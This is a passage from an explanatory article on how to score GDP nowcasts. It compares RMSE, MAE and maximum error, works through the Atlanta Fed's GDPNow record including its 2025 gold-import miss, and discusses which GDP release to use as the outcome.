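A forecaster cannot subtract the bias in advance, because the ME is known only at the end of the period. Estimates from past errors are also imprecise. With 40 independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the ME is 0.19 points. Reifschneider and Tulip treat future forecasts as unbiased because they attribute much of the past bias to rare events such as the financial crisis and expect forecasters to learn from their mistakes. This assumption is reasonable for GDP but less convincing for interest rates, which forecasters had been overpredicting since the mid-1980s.

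### Mean and median nowcasts

A forecaster who is unsure about growth has a distribution of possible outcomes in mind but publishes one number. The mean of that distribution has the lowest expected squared error, because the expected squared error of any nowcast x is the variance of the outcome plus (mean − x)².

The expected absolute error is smallest when the nowcast is the median of the probability distribution of the outcome. A small increase in the nowcast adds to the error if the outcome is lower and reduces it by the same amount if the outcome is higher. Raising the nowcast therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability is above it.

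The mean and median are equal in a symmetric distribution but can be far apart in a skewed one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a strike will end soon and growth will be 2%, and a 20% chance that the strike will drag on and growth will be −3%. The mean is 1% and the median is 2%.

| Nowcast, % | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error | Expected error, sign kept |
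|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (mean) | 1.6 | 2.00 | 0.0 |
| 2.0 (median) | 1.0 | 2.24 | −1.0 |

A forecaster judged by MAE should publish the median, 2.0%, and one judged by RMSE should publish the mean, 1.0%, although 1.0% is not a possible outcome in this example. The median would stay at 2.0% even if the bad outcome were −10%. Publishing the median also produces a negative mean error (ME), which a reader could mistake for poor forecasting.

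Gneiting demonstrated the problem with a simulated asset price that is usually low but sometimes jumps. One forecaster knew the process and always predicted the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days the informed forecaster had a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. If the informed forecaster had predicted the median, which was less than half the mean, their MAE would have been 0.86.

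Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either announce the score in advance or say whether they want a mean or a median, but few do. Reifschneider and Tulip report that the Congressional Budget Office publishes mean forecasts, while the Federal Reserve's staff usually view theirs as the most likely outcome (the mode). Developers fit most statistical nowcasting models by least squares, which estimates the mean, so RMSE is the matching score for these models.

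### Two models over eight quarters

RMSE and MAE can also rank two models differently when the forecasts are equally well suited to both scores. If model A misses by 0.5 point in each of eight quarters, and model B misses by 0.3 in seven and by 1.7 in the other, model B has the lower MAE (0.475 against 0.5) but the higher RMSE (0.66 against 0.5).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 7 × 0.3 + 1.7 = 3.8 |
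| MAE | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Sum of squared errors | 8 × 0.25 = 2.0 | 7 × 0.09 + 2.89 = 3.52 |
| RMSE | 0.50 | 0.66 |

B has the lower MAE and A the lower RMSE. B's one bad quarter accounts for 45% of its absolute error but 82% of its squared error. If B had missed by less than about 1.17 points in that quarter, it would have had the lower error on both measures, and if it had missed by more than 1.9 points, A would have.

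A user who updates a forecast every month and can tolerate an occasional bad quarter may prefer B. A central bank that might raise interest rates at the start of a recession because of one wrong nowcast has good reason to prefer A, which also has the smaller maximum error. But the comparison depends on a single quarter, and eight quarters are too few to tell whether B is prone to large errors or was unlucky once.

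### The ratio of MAE to RMSE

For any set of n errors,

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE.

The lower bound follows from the identity RMSE² = MAE² + the variance of the absolute errors, which *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (Brassington, 2017) uses to compare the scores. The two scores are equal only if every error has the same size, as with model A. RMSE reaches the upper bound when one quarter contains all the error. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give an MAE and an RMSE of 2, while errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8 give the same MAE but an RMSE of 4.

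If the errors are normally distributed around zero, MAE divided by RMSE tends to √(2/π), or about 0.80. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, confirmed this value with simulated errors. A much lower ratio suggests a few large misses, so readers can use it to check for them when a study publishes both scores but not the errors. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends reporting the ratio alongside the two scores.

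The check needs a reasonably long record because, for normal errors, the ratio varies between samples with a standard deviation of roughly 0.21/√n, or about 0.08 for eight quarters. Model B's ratio of 0.72 is therefore within ordinary sampling variation.

According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page, the final live nowcasts for 2011Q3 to 2025Q2 had an MAE of 0.77 percentage points and an RMSE of 1.17 against the first release. The ratio of MAE to RMSE is 0.66, about five standard deviations below the value expected for 56 quarters of normally distributed errors. Normal errors with the same RMSE would have had an MAE of about 0.93. GDPNow's typical error is therefore smaller than one would expect from the RMSE, but it occasionally makes much larger errors.

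The scores also fell as quarters were added. An older version of the Atlanta Fed's page gives an MAE of 0.82 and an RMSE of 1.22 up to 2022Q3. Together, the two sets of figures imply an MAE of roughly 0.6 and an RMSE of roughly 0.9 for the next eleven quarters. Those quarters include 2025Q1, when, as Higgins (2025) notes in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, the final GDPNow error was the largest since 2020. A version of the model that adjusted for that winter's surge in gold imports had a smaller but still notable error.

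A low ratio can also come from changes in volatility. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the quarters and 1.5 in the other half, the ratio is 0.71, even though no single quarter is unusual for its period. This may explain part of the GDPNow figure, since Higgins, who created the model, found it less accurate in 2021–22 than before the pandemic or in 2023–24. Bias can raise the ratio, which approaches 1 when a model always misses on the same side by a similar amount, so the check is only reliable if the ME is small.

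### RMSE relative to a benchmark

An RMSE is hard to judge on its own because some periods are harder to nowcast than others. The Atlanta Fed gives an RMSE of 1.15 for a back-test of GDPNow on revised data from 2000 to 2013, almost the same as the 1.17 for its live nowcasts. The two figures cover mostly different quarters, so we can learn little from their closeness about the effect of using revised data.

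Researchers therefore usually divide the model's RMSE by that of a simple benchmark over the same quarters:

relative RMSE = RMSE(model) / RMSE(benchmark).

A relative RMSE of 0.85 means that the model's RMSE is 15% lower than the benchmark's. Common benchmarks are an equation that uses only past GDP growth, a forecast of no change from the previous quarter, and average past growth. Reifschneider and Tulip make a similar comparison with the standard deviation of the outcomes, which is the RMSE from predicting the period's average growth every year. That standard deviation was 1.8 percentage points for US growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter.

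| Forecast made in | Year forecast | Average RMSE | RMSE / 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter | Current | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Third quarter | Current | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| First quarter | Current | 1.62 | 0.90 |
| Fourth quarter | Next | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| First quarter | Next | 2.13 | 1.18 |

Measured by squared error relative to the variance, fourth-quarter forecasts removed about three quarters of the uncertainty about the current year (1 − 0.49²), partly because forecasters could already use published data for some of the year. Forecasts made more than a year ahead were less accurate than using the period's average growth as the forecast. That comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody knows the average until the period ends.

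The model and the benchmark also need to use information up to the same date. In fourth-quarter forecasts of current-year growth, the Federal Reserve's staff had an RMSE of 0.79 and the Survey of Professional Forecasters had 0.95, a relative RMSE of 0.83. But the staff usually finished their forecast in mid-December, while the survey came out in November. Reifschneider and Tulip suggest that this timing may account for the staff's advantage.

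A weak benchmark can make any model look good, especially in a crisis. Suppose a model and a no-change benchmark both miss by 1 point in 39 quarters. In the fortieth, output rebounds from a collapse, and the model misses by 4 points and the benchmark by 30. The relative RMSE is 0.24, although the model was better in only one quarter. The relative MAE is 0.62. Studies that include 2020 should therefore also report the ratio excluding that year. Even without such a quarter, a ratio slightly below 1 may be due to chance, which significance tests can assess.

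### RMSE as an uncertainty band

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes the average RMSE of past forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. Its band extends one RMSE on each side of the forecast. Reifschneider and Tulip explain that about 70% of outcomes (68% before rounding) should fall inside the band if future errors are stable, unbiased and normally distributed. Under the same assumptions, a band of one MAE on each side would cover about 58%.

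They counted how many errors from 1996 to 2015 were within one RMSE. At the shortest horizon, the share was 78% for GDP growth and 84% for consumer price inflation. Only the inflation figure differed from 68% by more than chance would readily explain, but their samples were small and the test had little power. We would expect a share above 68% when a few large misses raise the RMSE and widen the band. Model B is an extreme case, with seven of its eight errors inside the band.

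An RMSE of 1.17 gives a band from 1.7% to 4.1% around GDPNow's 25 November estimate of 2.9% for 2026Q4. This band is too narrow, because the 1.17 comes from nowcasts made just before the first release, and the November estimate was made about two months before that release. A correct band would use the RMSE of nowcasts made equally far ahead. Higgins also warns that the uncertainty around GDPNow varies over time, and judged in October 2025 that it was probably higher than before the pandemic.

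Hindsight makes bands from replays too narrow, but Reifschneider and Tulip note that models also leave out information that forecasters had at the time, which makes the bands too wide. We cannot assume that the two effects cancel.

### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

The best-known recent argument about the two scores was among environmental scientists. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE) over the root mean square error (RMSE)*, argued that RMSE does not measure average error. It varies with the average size of the errors, with how much their sizes differ, and with √n, so a reader cannot tell why one RMSE is higher than another. They wanted scientists to base all comparisons of average error on MAE.

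Chai and Draxler replied that this proves only that RMSE and MAE are different. MAE is just as ambiguous, because it can vary while RMSE stays the same. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 and errors of 4, 0, 0 and 0 both have an RMSE of 2, but their MAEs are 2 and 1. They also simulated normal errors and found that the RMSE stayed close to its true value for samples of a hundred to a million errors. Having more errors raises the upper bound on RMSE without raising RMSE itself.

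Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura make a better version of the sample-size argument in their 2017 article in *Eos*. They point out that a longer period is more likely to contain outliers, which raise the RMSE disproportionately. They also quote the forecasting researcher J. S. Armstrong, who told practitioners in 2001, "Do not use Root Mean Square Error." On outliers, Chai and Draxler argue that a normal distribution already allows for some large errors, and that giving them more weight helps to tell models apart. They would discard errors several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, particularly in small samples.

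This answer is weaker for nowcasts than for weather models. Chai and Draxler rely on samples of a hundred or more, which would require at least 25 years of quarterly GDP data, and the GDPNow errors are clearly not normally distributed. Discarding the quarters with the largest errors would also remove the crises, when policymakers most need a good nowcast.

Another dispute concerned the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points cannot exceed the distance via a third. Willmott and his co-authors claimed that scores based on squares violate it. Chai and Draxler showed that this is true of the mean squared error but not of RMSE. In nowcasting, the rule limits how much the choice of outcome can change a score. A nowcast's RMSE against the latest vintage cannot exceed its RMSE against the first release plus the root mean squared revision between them. Adding GDPNow's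 1.17 to the 1.56 that Fixler and colleagues found for US revisions would give a limit of about 2.7 points, though the two figures cover different periods.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that both sides of the debate overlooked what statisticians had long known, that the choice depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent and normal, the model with the lowest RMSE is the one most likely to have produced the data, because the errors enter the log-likelihood as −Σe²/(2σ²). If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, they enter as −Σ|e|/b, and the model with the lowest MAE is the most likely. Hodson traces the debate back more than two centuries. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher proved that squared errors were best for normal data, but let the astronomer Arthur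 Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often worked better in practice.

When both distributions are fitted by maximum likelihood, the Laplace fits the errors better than the normal if MAE/RMSE is below about 0.76. GDPNow's ratio is 0.66, and at that ratio, 56 independent quarterly errors would be a few thousand times as likely under the Laplace distribution as under the normal. By Hodson's rule, MAE is therefore the better score for GDPNow.

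However, the likelihood does not measure how much harm a mistake does. If a miss of 4 points does more than twice the damage of a miss of 2, a central bank should give it more than twice the weight, whatever the distribution of errors. Gneiting's approach handles this better because it starts from the user's loss and matches the forecast to it. Hodson's rule is more useful for fitting a model or finding the most plausible one, while Gneiting's approach is more useful for deciding which nowcast to use.

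Chai and Draxler also disagree with Hodson about publishing both scores. They recommend a combination of measures because any single number leaves out part of the error distribution. Hodson objects that readers then have to weigh two overlapping scores without guidance, and would report only one when the evidence clearly favours it. The case for reporting both is stronger for nowcasts, since the second score adds only one column and shows whether large misses drive the result. The tester should still name the main score before running the models, to avoid choosing whichever one favours the new model.

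With very few quarters, neither score is reliable. In Chai and Draxler's simulations with a true RMSE of 1, samples of ten errors gave values from 0.81 to 1.10, and samples of four gave values from 0.65 to 1.48. They suggest printing the individual errors in such cases. For an eight-quarter comparison, the errors fit in one short table.

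## Maximum absolute error

RMSE and MAE are averages, so one very bad quarter can be hard to see among many good ones. The maximum absolute error (MaxE) is the size of the error in the worst quarter:

MaxE = max |e(t)|, taken over all n quarters.

For GDP growth, the maximum absolute error is measured in percentage points, like RMSE and MAE. It ignores the sign of the error, so a nowcast that is 2 points too high counts the same as one that is 2 points too low.

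### Bounds and sample length

For any set of n errors,

RMSE ≤ MaxE ≤ √n × RMSE.

No squared error is larger than MaxE², so the average of the squared errors, RMSE², cannot be larger either. This gives the lower bound, MaxE ≥ RMSE. The squared errors add up to n × RMSE², and MaxE² is one of them, which gives the upper bound, MaxE ≤ √n × RMSE. As with MAE and RMSE, MaxE and RMSE are equal when every error has the same size. MaxE reaches its upper bound when a single quarter contains all the error.

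MaxE depends only on the quarter with the largest error. If a developer halved the errors in all the other quarters, RMSE and MAE would fall but MaxE would stay the same. MaxE also cannot fall as the sample lengthens, because a new quarter can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. A model with a fifteen-year record therefore tends to have a higher MaxE than an equally good model with a five-year record, so MaxE figures are comparable only when they cover the same quarters.

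### The midpoint nowcast

The best nowcast is the mean of the possible outcomes under RMSE and the median under MAE. The midpoint of the range of outcomes minimises the largest possible error. In the earlier strike example, growth would be either 2%, with a probability of 80%, or −3%.

| Nowcast, % | Largest possible error | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
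| 1.0 (mean) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 (median) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.24 |
| −0.5 (midpoint) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.50 |

The midpoint would still be −0.5% if the chance of a long strike were one in a thousand. Few users would want a nowcast that ignores probabilities. GDP growth also has no fixed upper or lower limit, so in practice a forecaster could not say where the midpoint is. MaxE is a poor target for fitting a model, though it is useful for describing a record of errors.

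### MaxE divided by RMSE

A MaxE of 3 points may be normal for one model and alarming for another, so it helps to compare it with the model's RMSE. The expected ratio of MaxE to RMSE depends on the number of periods.

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The probability that one error is within m standard deviations of zero is 2Φ(m) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all n errors are within that distance is the same expression raised to the power n. Setting it to one half gives the median of MaxE, measured in standard deviations:

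(2Φ(m) − 1)ⁿ = 0.5, so m = Φ⁻¹((1 + 0.5^(1/n)) / 2).

For 40 periods, 0.5^(1/40) ≈ 0.983, so m = Φ⁻¹(0.991) ≈ 2.4. The table also shows the range containing the middle 90% of samples, and the median for errors with the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution.

| Periods | Median, normal errors | Middle 90%, normal errors | Median, Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.2 | 2.9 |
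| 73 | 2.6 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.2 to 3.5 | 3.5 |

Lengthening the sample from 20 to 100 periods raises the typical MaxE by about 27%, even though the model is just as accurate. Over 40 quarters, one model's MaxE could easily be 1.8 standard deviations and an equally accurate model's 3.2. The true standard deviation is unknown, so in practice the tester divides MaxE by the sample RMSE. The RMSE includes the largest error, which lowers the ratio slightly in short samples.

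A ratio far above the normal range suggests fat tails or one special event, but doesn't show which. Changes in volatility lower MAE/RMSE but raise this ratio. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5, each in half of 40 quarters, the median ratio is about 2.8, compared with 2.4 when volatility is constant.

The check can also miss large errors when there are several of them, because together they raise the RMSE and lower the ratio of maximum error to RMSE. Four errors of 4 points and 36 errors of 0.5 give an RMSE of 1.35 and a ratio of 3.0, which is inside the normal range for 40 periods. A single error of 4 points among 39 errors of 0.5 gives a ratio of 5.0.

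### GDPNow's largest errors

GDPNow adds up statistical forecasts of 13 components of GDP, using methods similar to BEA's and no judgmental adjustments. The Atlanta Fed has stored its nowcasts since August 2011 and published them online since July 2014. The MAE of 0.77 and RMSE of 1.17 given earlier cover 2011Q3 to 2025Q2 and are still the latest on the Atlanta Fed's page. The five largest errors in that period are BEA's first releases minus the final nowcasts in the Atlanta Fed's data.

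| Quarter | Final nowcast, % | First release, % | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020Q3 | 37.0 | 33.1 | −3.9 |
| 2020Q1 | −1.0 | −4.8 | −3.8 |
| 2020Q4 | 7.2 | 4.0 | −3.2 |
| 2025Q1 | −2.7 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| 2011Q4 | 5.2 | 2.8 | −2.4 |

GDPNow's MaxE was 2.4 points until the pandemic. It rose to 3.8 with the April 2020 release and to 3.9 that October, where it has remained. Improved accuracy since 2022 has lowered the MAE and RMSE but cannot lower the MaxE, which is the largest error to date.

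GDPNow's MaxE is 3.3 times its RMSE. If the errors were normal, the largest of 56 would be at least 3.3 standard deviations about 5% of the time, so this ratio alone is only weak evidence of fat tails. The ratio of MAE to RMSE gave much stronger evidence. The MaxE ratio is weaker evidence because three errors of more than 3 points in one year raised the RMSE as well as the maximum, which is the blind spot described above. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution, the median ratio would be 3.1, so 3.3 would be unremarkable.

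GDPNow missed 2020Q1 because it lacked data. Real spending on services fell by 9.5% in March alone, and at the time the model had March figures for only a few services, such as electricity, gas and restaurant meals. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Nowcasting GDP Growth* (2020), a correct forecast for the other services would have led the model to slightly overstate the fall in consumer spending. BEA itself drew on private credit card data that it does not routinely use.

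The model contributed more to the later errors in 2020. *How Has GDPNow Performed during the Pandemic?* (Higgins 2021) traced a large part of the 2020Q3 miss to GDPNow's projection of the fees that state and local governments charge, mainly for hospitals and tuition. BEA subtracts these fees from government spending to avoid counting them twice. The fees collapsed in the spring and then rebounded, but GDPNow projected a further fall, so its estimate of growth was too high. The same problem contributed to the error of −1.5 points in 2021Q1. The day before BEA released its first estimate of 6.4% for that quarter, GDPNow predicted 7.9%, and a modified version that gave the pandemic less influence on some equations predicted 5.5%.

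### Accuracy before and after 2020

In its early years, GDPNow was about as accurate as professional forecasters. The Atlanta Fed found that over GDPNow's first 19 quarters, nowcasts made about two weeks before the release had an MAE of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the average forecast in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

Higgins and McTier (2022), in *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic*, compared final forecasts from GDPNow and a survey of human forecasters before and after the start of 2020. Both had an MAE of about 0.5 in the five and a half years before the pandemic. From the start of 2020 to 2022Q1, GDPNow's MAE was 1.9 and the survey's was 1.7, so the human forecasters' accuracy worsened almost as much. Some of GDPNow's better results in this period were lucky, because large errors in the components offset each other in the second and fourth quarters of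 2021.

Nowcasts have partly regained their pre-pandemic accuracy. Higgins (2025), in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*, reports an MAE of 0.51 for 2014Q2 to 2019Q4 and 0.65 for 2021Q1 to 2025Q1. Accuracy fell more at longer horizons. Before the pandemic, nowcasts made 80 days before the release were about as accurate as those made 20 days before it have been since 2021.

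The MAE of 0.65 leaves out 2020 and, for early 2025, uses a version of the model that excludes gold. The standard version's error in 2025Q1 was 2.4 points instead of 1.2, and using it would raise the MAE for those 17 quarters to about 0.72.

### Gold imports in early 2025

In the winter of 2024–25, owners moved gold from foreign vaults to the United States because they expected tariffs. Gold imports had recently been 1 to 4 billion dollars a month. They reached 13.2 billion in December and 32.6 billion in January, and the January increase accounted for 60% of the widening of the goods trade deficit, according to Higgins's analysis, which the Atlanta Fed quotes.

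Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because consumption, investment and inventories already include spending on foreign goods. Gold that moves between vaults does not enter those totals, so BEA leaves it out of the trade figures it uses for GDP. GDPNow, however, subtracted it like any other import.

The trade data did not show the cause at first. The advance report of 28 February gave only broad categories, and the figures for gold came out with the full report on 6 March. Even in the detailed statistics, the gold was easy to miss because, as Higgins points out, the Census Bureau classifies gold bars as "special metal shapes".

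GDPNow's growth estimate was −1.5% on 28 February, down from 2.3% the week before. The Atlanta Fed normally keeps the model's code fixed until the quarter's first GDP figure is out, and had previously made an exception only during the pandemic. Within a week, Higgins built a second version that removes gold from exports and imports but is otherwise almost identical. The Atlanta Fed published both versions from 6 March and made the gold-adjusted one its standard on 30 April.

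The standard model started the quarter at 2.9%, according to tracking slides from the Atlanta Fed (2025). It reached its lowest point on 1 April, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow -3.7% versus -2.8% previously (March 28)* (2025). The April figures before the final nowcast come from Atlanta Fed updates (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Standard model, % | Gold-adjusted model, % |
|---|---|---|
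| 31 January | 2.9 | – |
| 28 February | −1.5 | – |
| 28 March | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| 1 April | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| 17 April | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| 24 April | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| 29 April (final) | −2.7 | −1.5 |

On 30 April BEA published a first estimate of −0.3%. The standard model had missed by 2.4 points, its largest error since 2020, and the gold-adjusted model by 1.2 points, according to an Atlanta Fed statement quoted in investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow growth estimate for Q2 is 2.4%* (2025). Five days earlier, the gold-adjusted nowcast had almost exactly matched BEA's figure. The model's final update probably added a new surge in March imports without a matching rise in inventories.

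### Model failure or data mismatch

Gold explains only half of the 2.4 points. The largest error in any component was in inventories. Both versions had inventories adding 0.30 point to growth, while BEA's first estimate was 2.25 points. The rest of the error is simple arithmetic:

| Source of the error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gold in the trade data | +1.2 |
| Inventories | +1.95 |
| All other components together | about −0.75 |
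| Total | +2.4 |

Part of the inventory error arose from an adjustment BEA made for March. Companies were also importing large quantities of medicines, but the Census Bureau's inventory data did not show a corresponding increase in stocks, so BEA added its own adjustment. In the May 2025 data, BEA put the March increase in non-durable goods wholesalers' stocks at $17.4 billion, compared with $0.4 billion in the Census Bureau's data. GDPNow relied on the two series matching, as they almost always had before that month.

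Higgins estimated the effect by putting BEA's March inventory figures into the model. This raised the contribution of inventories by 0.84 point, or by 1.02 points with a slightly different method. The Wall Street Journal cited an estimate of 1.2 points. These estimates would leave between 0.75 and 1.1 points of the inventory error as ordinary forecast error.

Most of the miss came from differences between the monthly source data and the figures BEA used for GDP. It was still a failure of the nowcast, because GDPNow is meant to predict BEA's figure, and users who relied on it were misled. The gold mismatch was avoidable, because BEA's exclusion of gold is a standing rule that a model could have followed from the beginning. The error from ignoring that rule had been small earlier only because gold imports had been small. The inventory adjustment was a one-off decision that BEA did not announce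 until the GDP release, so a model that uses only published data could not have included it.

The Atlanta Fed has fixed the gold problem, so an error of 2.4 points overstates the risk of another that large. The inventory problem remained unsolved and also affected the next quarter. GDPNow estimated first-quarter inventory investment at $97 billion in 2017 dollars, while BEA's June figure was $160 billion. Higgins calculates that the gap was equivalent to 1.08 percentage points of second-quarter growth, because inventory investment adds less to growth when it starts from a higher level.

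GDPNow's errors have been smaller since. BEA first estimated growth in 2025Q3 at 4.3%, 0.8 point above the final nowcast. The errors in the next two quarters were −1.6 and +0.8 points, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026). For 2026Q3, the Atlanta Fed (2026) reports a final nowcast of 3.3% and an error of 0.1 point.

### Reasons to report MaxE

A single large miss can do more harm than many small ones. A central bank that had taken GDPNow's −2.7% at face value might have cut interest rates to fight a recession, but final sales to private domestic purchasers, a measure of demand that leaves out trade, inventories and government, grew by 3.0% that quarter in BEA's first estimate. A large miss can also damage the reputation of a statistical office that publishes its own early estimates, because the public is more likely to remember one large error than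 a low average error. The Finnish evaluation discussed below includes MaxE for output estimates of this kind.

The averages can hide this risk. If a model misses by 0.5 point in 39 quarters and by 4 points in one, its MAE is 0.59 and its RMSE is 0.80. A reader would not expect a 4-point error from either number. Readers can also understand MaxE without statistical training, and it leads them to ask what went wrong.

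### Reasons for caution

MaxE is a weak way to rank models because it uses only one observation from each. The worst quarter is often the same for every model in a comparison, usually one in 2020. The ranking then depends on which model happened to come closest in that unusual quarter, and a rerun with a slightly different set of indicators could reverse it.

The largest error is not always the most harmful. GDPNow overestimated growth by 3.9 percentage points in 2020Q3, but output was rebounding at an annual rate of 33%, and nobody would have made a very different decision with the right number. Its 2.4-point error in 2025Q1 was smaller but made a flat quarter look like a severe contraction.

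MaxE is also very sensitive to mistakes in the data, because a wrong figure is more likely than a correct one to produce the largest error. The St. Louis Fed's FRED database republishes the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow nowcasts. In June 2026 it listed 4.24% for 2025Q4, the estimate from around the start of February. The final nowcast, on 19 February, was 3.0%, and BEA's first estimate was 1.4%. Anyone using the FRED figure would calculate an error of −2.8 points instead of −1.6 and wrongly conclude that 2025Q4, not 2025Q1, had the largest miss since 2020. Over 50 or 60 quarters, the same mistake would change the MAE by only about 0.02 points.

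The choice of model version can matter as much. Replacing the standard nowcast for 2025Q1 with the gold-adjusted one lowers the RMSE for 2011Q3 to 2025Q2 from 1.17 to about 1.14, and the maximum error since the start of 2021 from 2.4 to 1.8 points. The worst quarter since then becomes 2021Q3, with 2022Q1 close behind. A live record should use the standard version, because it was the official model until the end of the quarter. The gold-adjusted version is more informative about the model in use today, although its developer wrote it after seeing the distortion.

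### Ways to make MaxE more informative

The simplest way to make a reported maximum error more useful is to add its date and cause. If a paper reports "3.9 points in 2020Q3, largely because of state and local government fees" instead of just "MaxE 3.9", readers can judge whether something similar could happen again.

Comparing other forecasters' errors for the same quarter helps to identify the cause of a large error. For 2020Q1, a CNBC survey taken shortly before the release predicted −5.3%, half a point from the first figure of −4.8%. Forecasters who could use news and unconventional data had anticipated the collapse, so GDPNow's error reflected a limitation of its design. In 2022Q1 the first figure was −1.4%, GDPNow's final nowcast was 0.4%, and Higgins and McTier report that professional forecasters generally expected around 1%. That release surprised almost all forecasters, and GDPNow's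 error of 1.8 points was smaller than most.

Testers can also list the three to five largest errors. For GDPNow, this list shows that the three largest fell in one year and the next two were nearly equal, whereas MaxE alone would suggest one exceptional quarter.

A high quantile of the absolute errors is more stable than the maximum. About 90% of GDPNow's errors up to 2025Q2 were no larger than 1.8 points, and the figure is almost the same for the gold-adjusted nowcast. But a quantile needs a fairly long record. With 20 quarters, only two errors lie above the 90% quantile, and the 95% quantile is close to the maximum.

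Finally, the earlier advice to report relative RMSE with and without 2020 applies to every score. Removing the four errors from GDPNow's published totals gives approximate scores for the remaining 52 quarters:

| Quarters scored | MAE | RMSE | MaxE | MaxE / RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011Q3–2025Q2 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| The same without 2020 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Four of the 56 quarters account for more than half of the total squared error. Without them, the ratio is 2.9, well within the range for normally distributed errors, for which the median ratio is about 2.5. Both rows are needed because the first includes the kind of crisis in which nowcasts matter most, and the second shows what to expect at other times.

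A model can be estimated without the crisis months of 2020 and still be scored on its forecasts for that year. Schorfheide and Song (2021) did this in *Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, using a model that combines monthly and quarterly series. The model performed poorly in 2020Q2 and then matched the median professional forecast. A MaxE for the whole period would probably show only the poor performance in 2020Q2.

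Data revisions can change even the list of largest errors. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.1% in 2025Q1 and 0.2% in 2025Q4 in the October 2026 vintage. Against those figures, GDPNow's final nowcasts missed by +2.8 and −2.8 points, so the gold episode no longer stands out as the worst miss since 2020. The 2026Q3 error grew from 0.1 to 1.0 point within a month, when BEA raised its growth estimate to 4.3%, as reported in Revell (2026), *US economy grew at a solid pace in third quarter*.

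## Which release counts as the outcome

GDPNow's final nowcast for 2025Q4 was 3.0%. BEA has since published four different growth figures for that quarter, and the size of the nowcast's error depends on which one the tester uses as the outcome.

| Outcome | Growth in 2025Q4, % | GDPNow's error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Third release | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Figure one year after the first release | not yet out | – |
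| Last vintage before the next benchmark revision | 0.2 so far | −2.8 so far |
| Latest vintage (November 2026) | 0.2 | −2.8 |

Croushore (2025) says in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* that there is no right answer about which figure to use as the outcome, because revisions may never end. He adds that researchers tend to pick one and seldom check whether their results hold for another.

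### Arguments for each candidate

The first release is the figure that investors, journalists and central banks react to. It usually also follows the definitions in force when the nowcaster made the estimate. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, considers it the natural choice for Wall Street forecasters trying to predict the first published number. But a model can score well against it by reproducing the trend projections in BEA's advance estimate instead of measuring the economy.

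The third release contains more complete survey data and normally arrives only two months after the first. Romer and Romer used it in their 2000 study of the Federal Reserve's information. For some series it is practically the earliest option, because BEA publishes corporate profits one or two months after its first GDP figure. For US GDP, however, the third estimate is hardly closer to the latest vintage than the advance estimate, so waiting for it has little benefit. The revisions included in the third release also vary by quarter. BEA published its third estimate for 2026Q2 together with the annual update, so that figure already included revisions that other quarters receive months later.

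A tester can also take every figure at the same age, for example one, two or three years after the quarter. By then, annual surveys and some tax records have come in, and every quarter has had the same time to be revised. But figures of the same age can still have been revised to different extents, because statistical offices revise on their own calendar. The choice of delay can also change the figure. US growth for 1977Q1 was 7.3% in the August 1978 vintage and 8.9% a year later, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one delay to the other. Waiting also excludes the newest quarters, so an evaluation run in early December 2026 with a three-year delay could not include any quarter after 2023Q3.

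Some researchers use the first annual revision instead, as Croushore did in 2019. For decades, BEA released this revision each July and covered the previous calendar year, so it came 16 months after the end of the first quarter but only seven months after the end of the fourth.

The last vintage before a benchmark revision is arguably the fairest to forecasters. It includes all the source data collected up to that point, but still measures what they were trying to predict. Forecasters in 1994, for example, were predicting output at the prices of a fixed base year, but BEA's switch to chain weighting in early 1996 changed the whole history of GDP. In July 2013 BEA began to count intellectual property products as output, which raised GDP in most periods, and Croushore finds it hard to imagine that a forecaster in 1971 would have allowed for that change.

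The drawback is that some figures have been revised much more than others. In Croushore's list of dates, the August 2023 vintage provides the outcome for every quarter from 2018Q2 to 2023Q2. The oldest of these figures had been through several annual updates, while the newest was less than two months old. Excluding the benchmark revision also excludes the better source data it incorporates.

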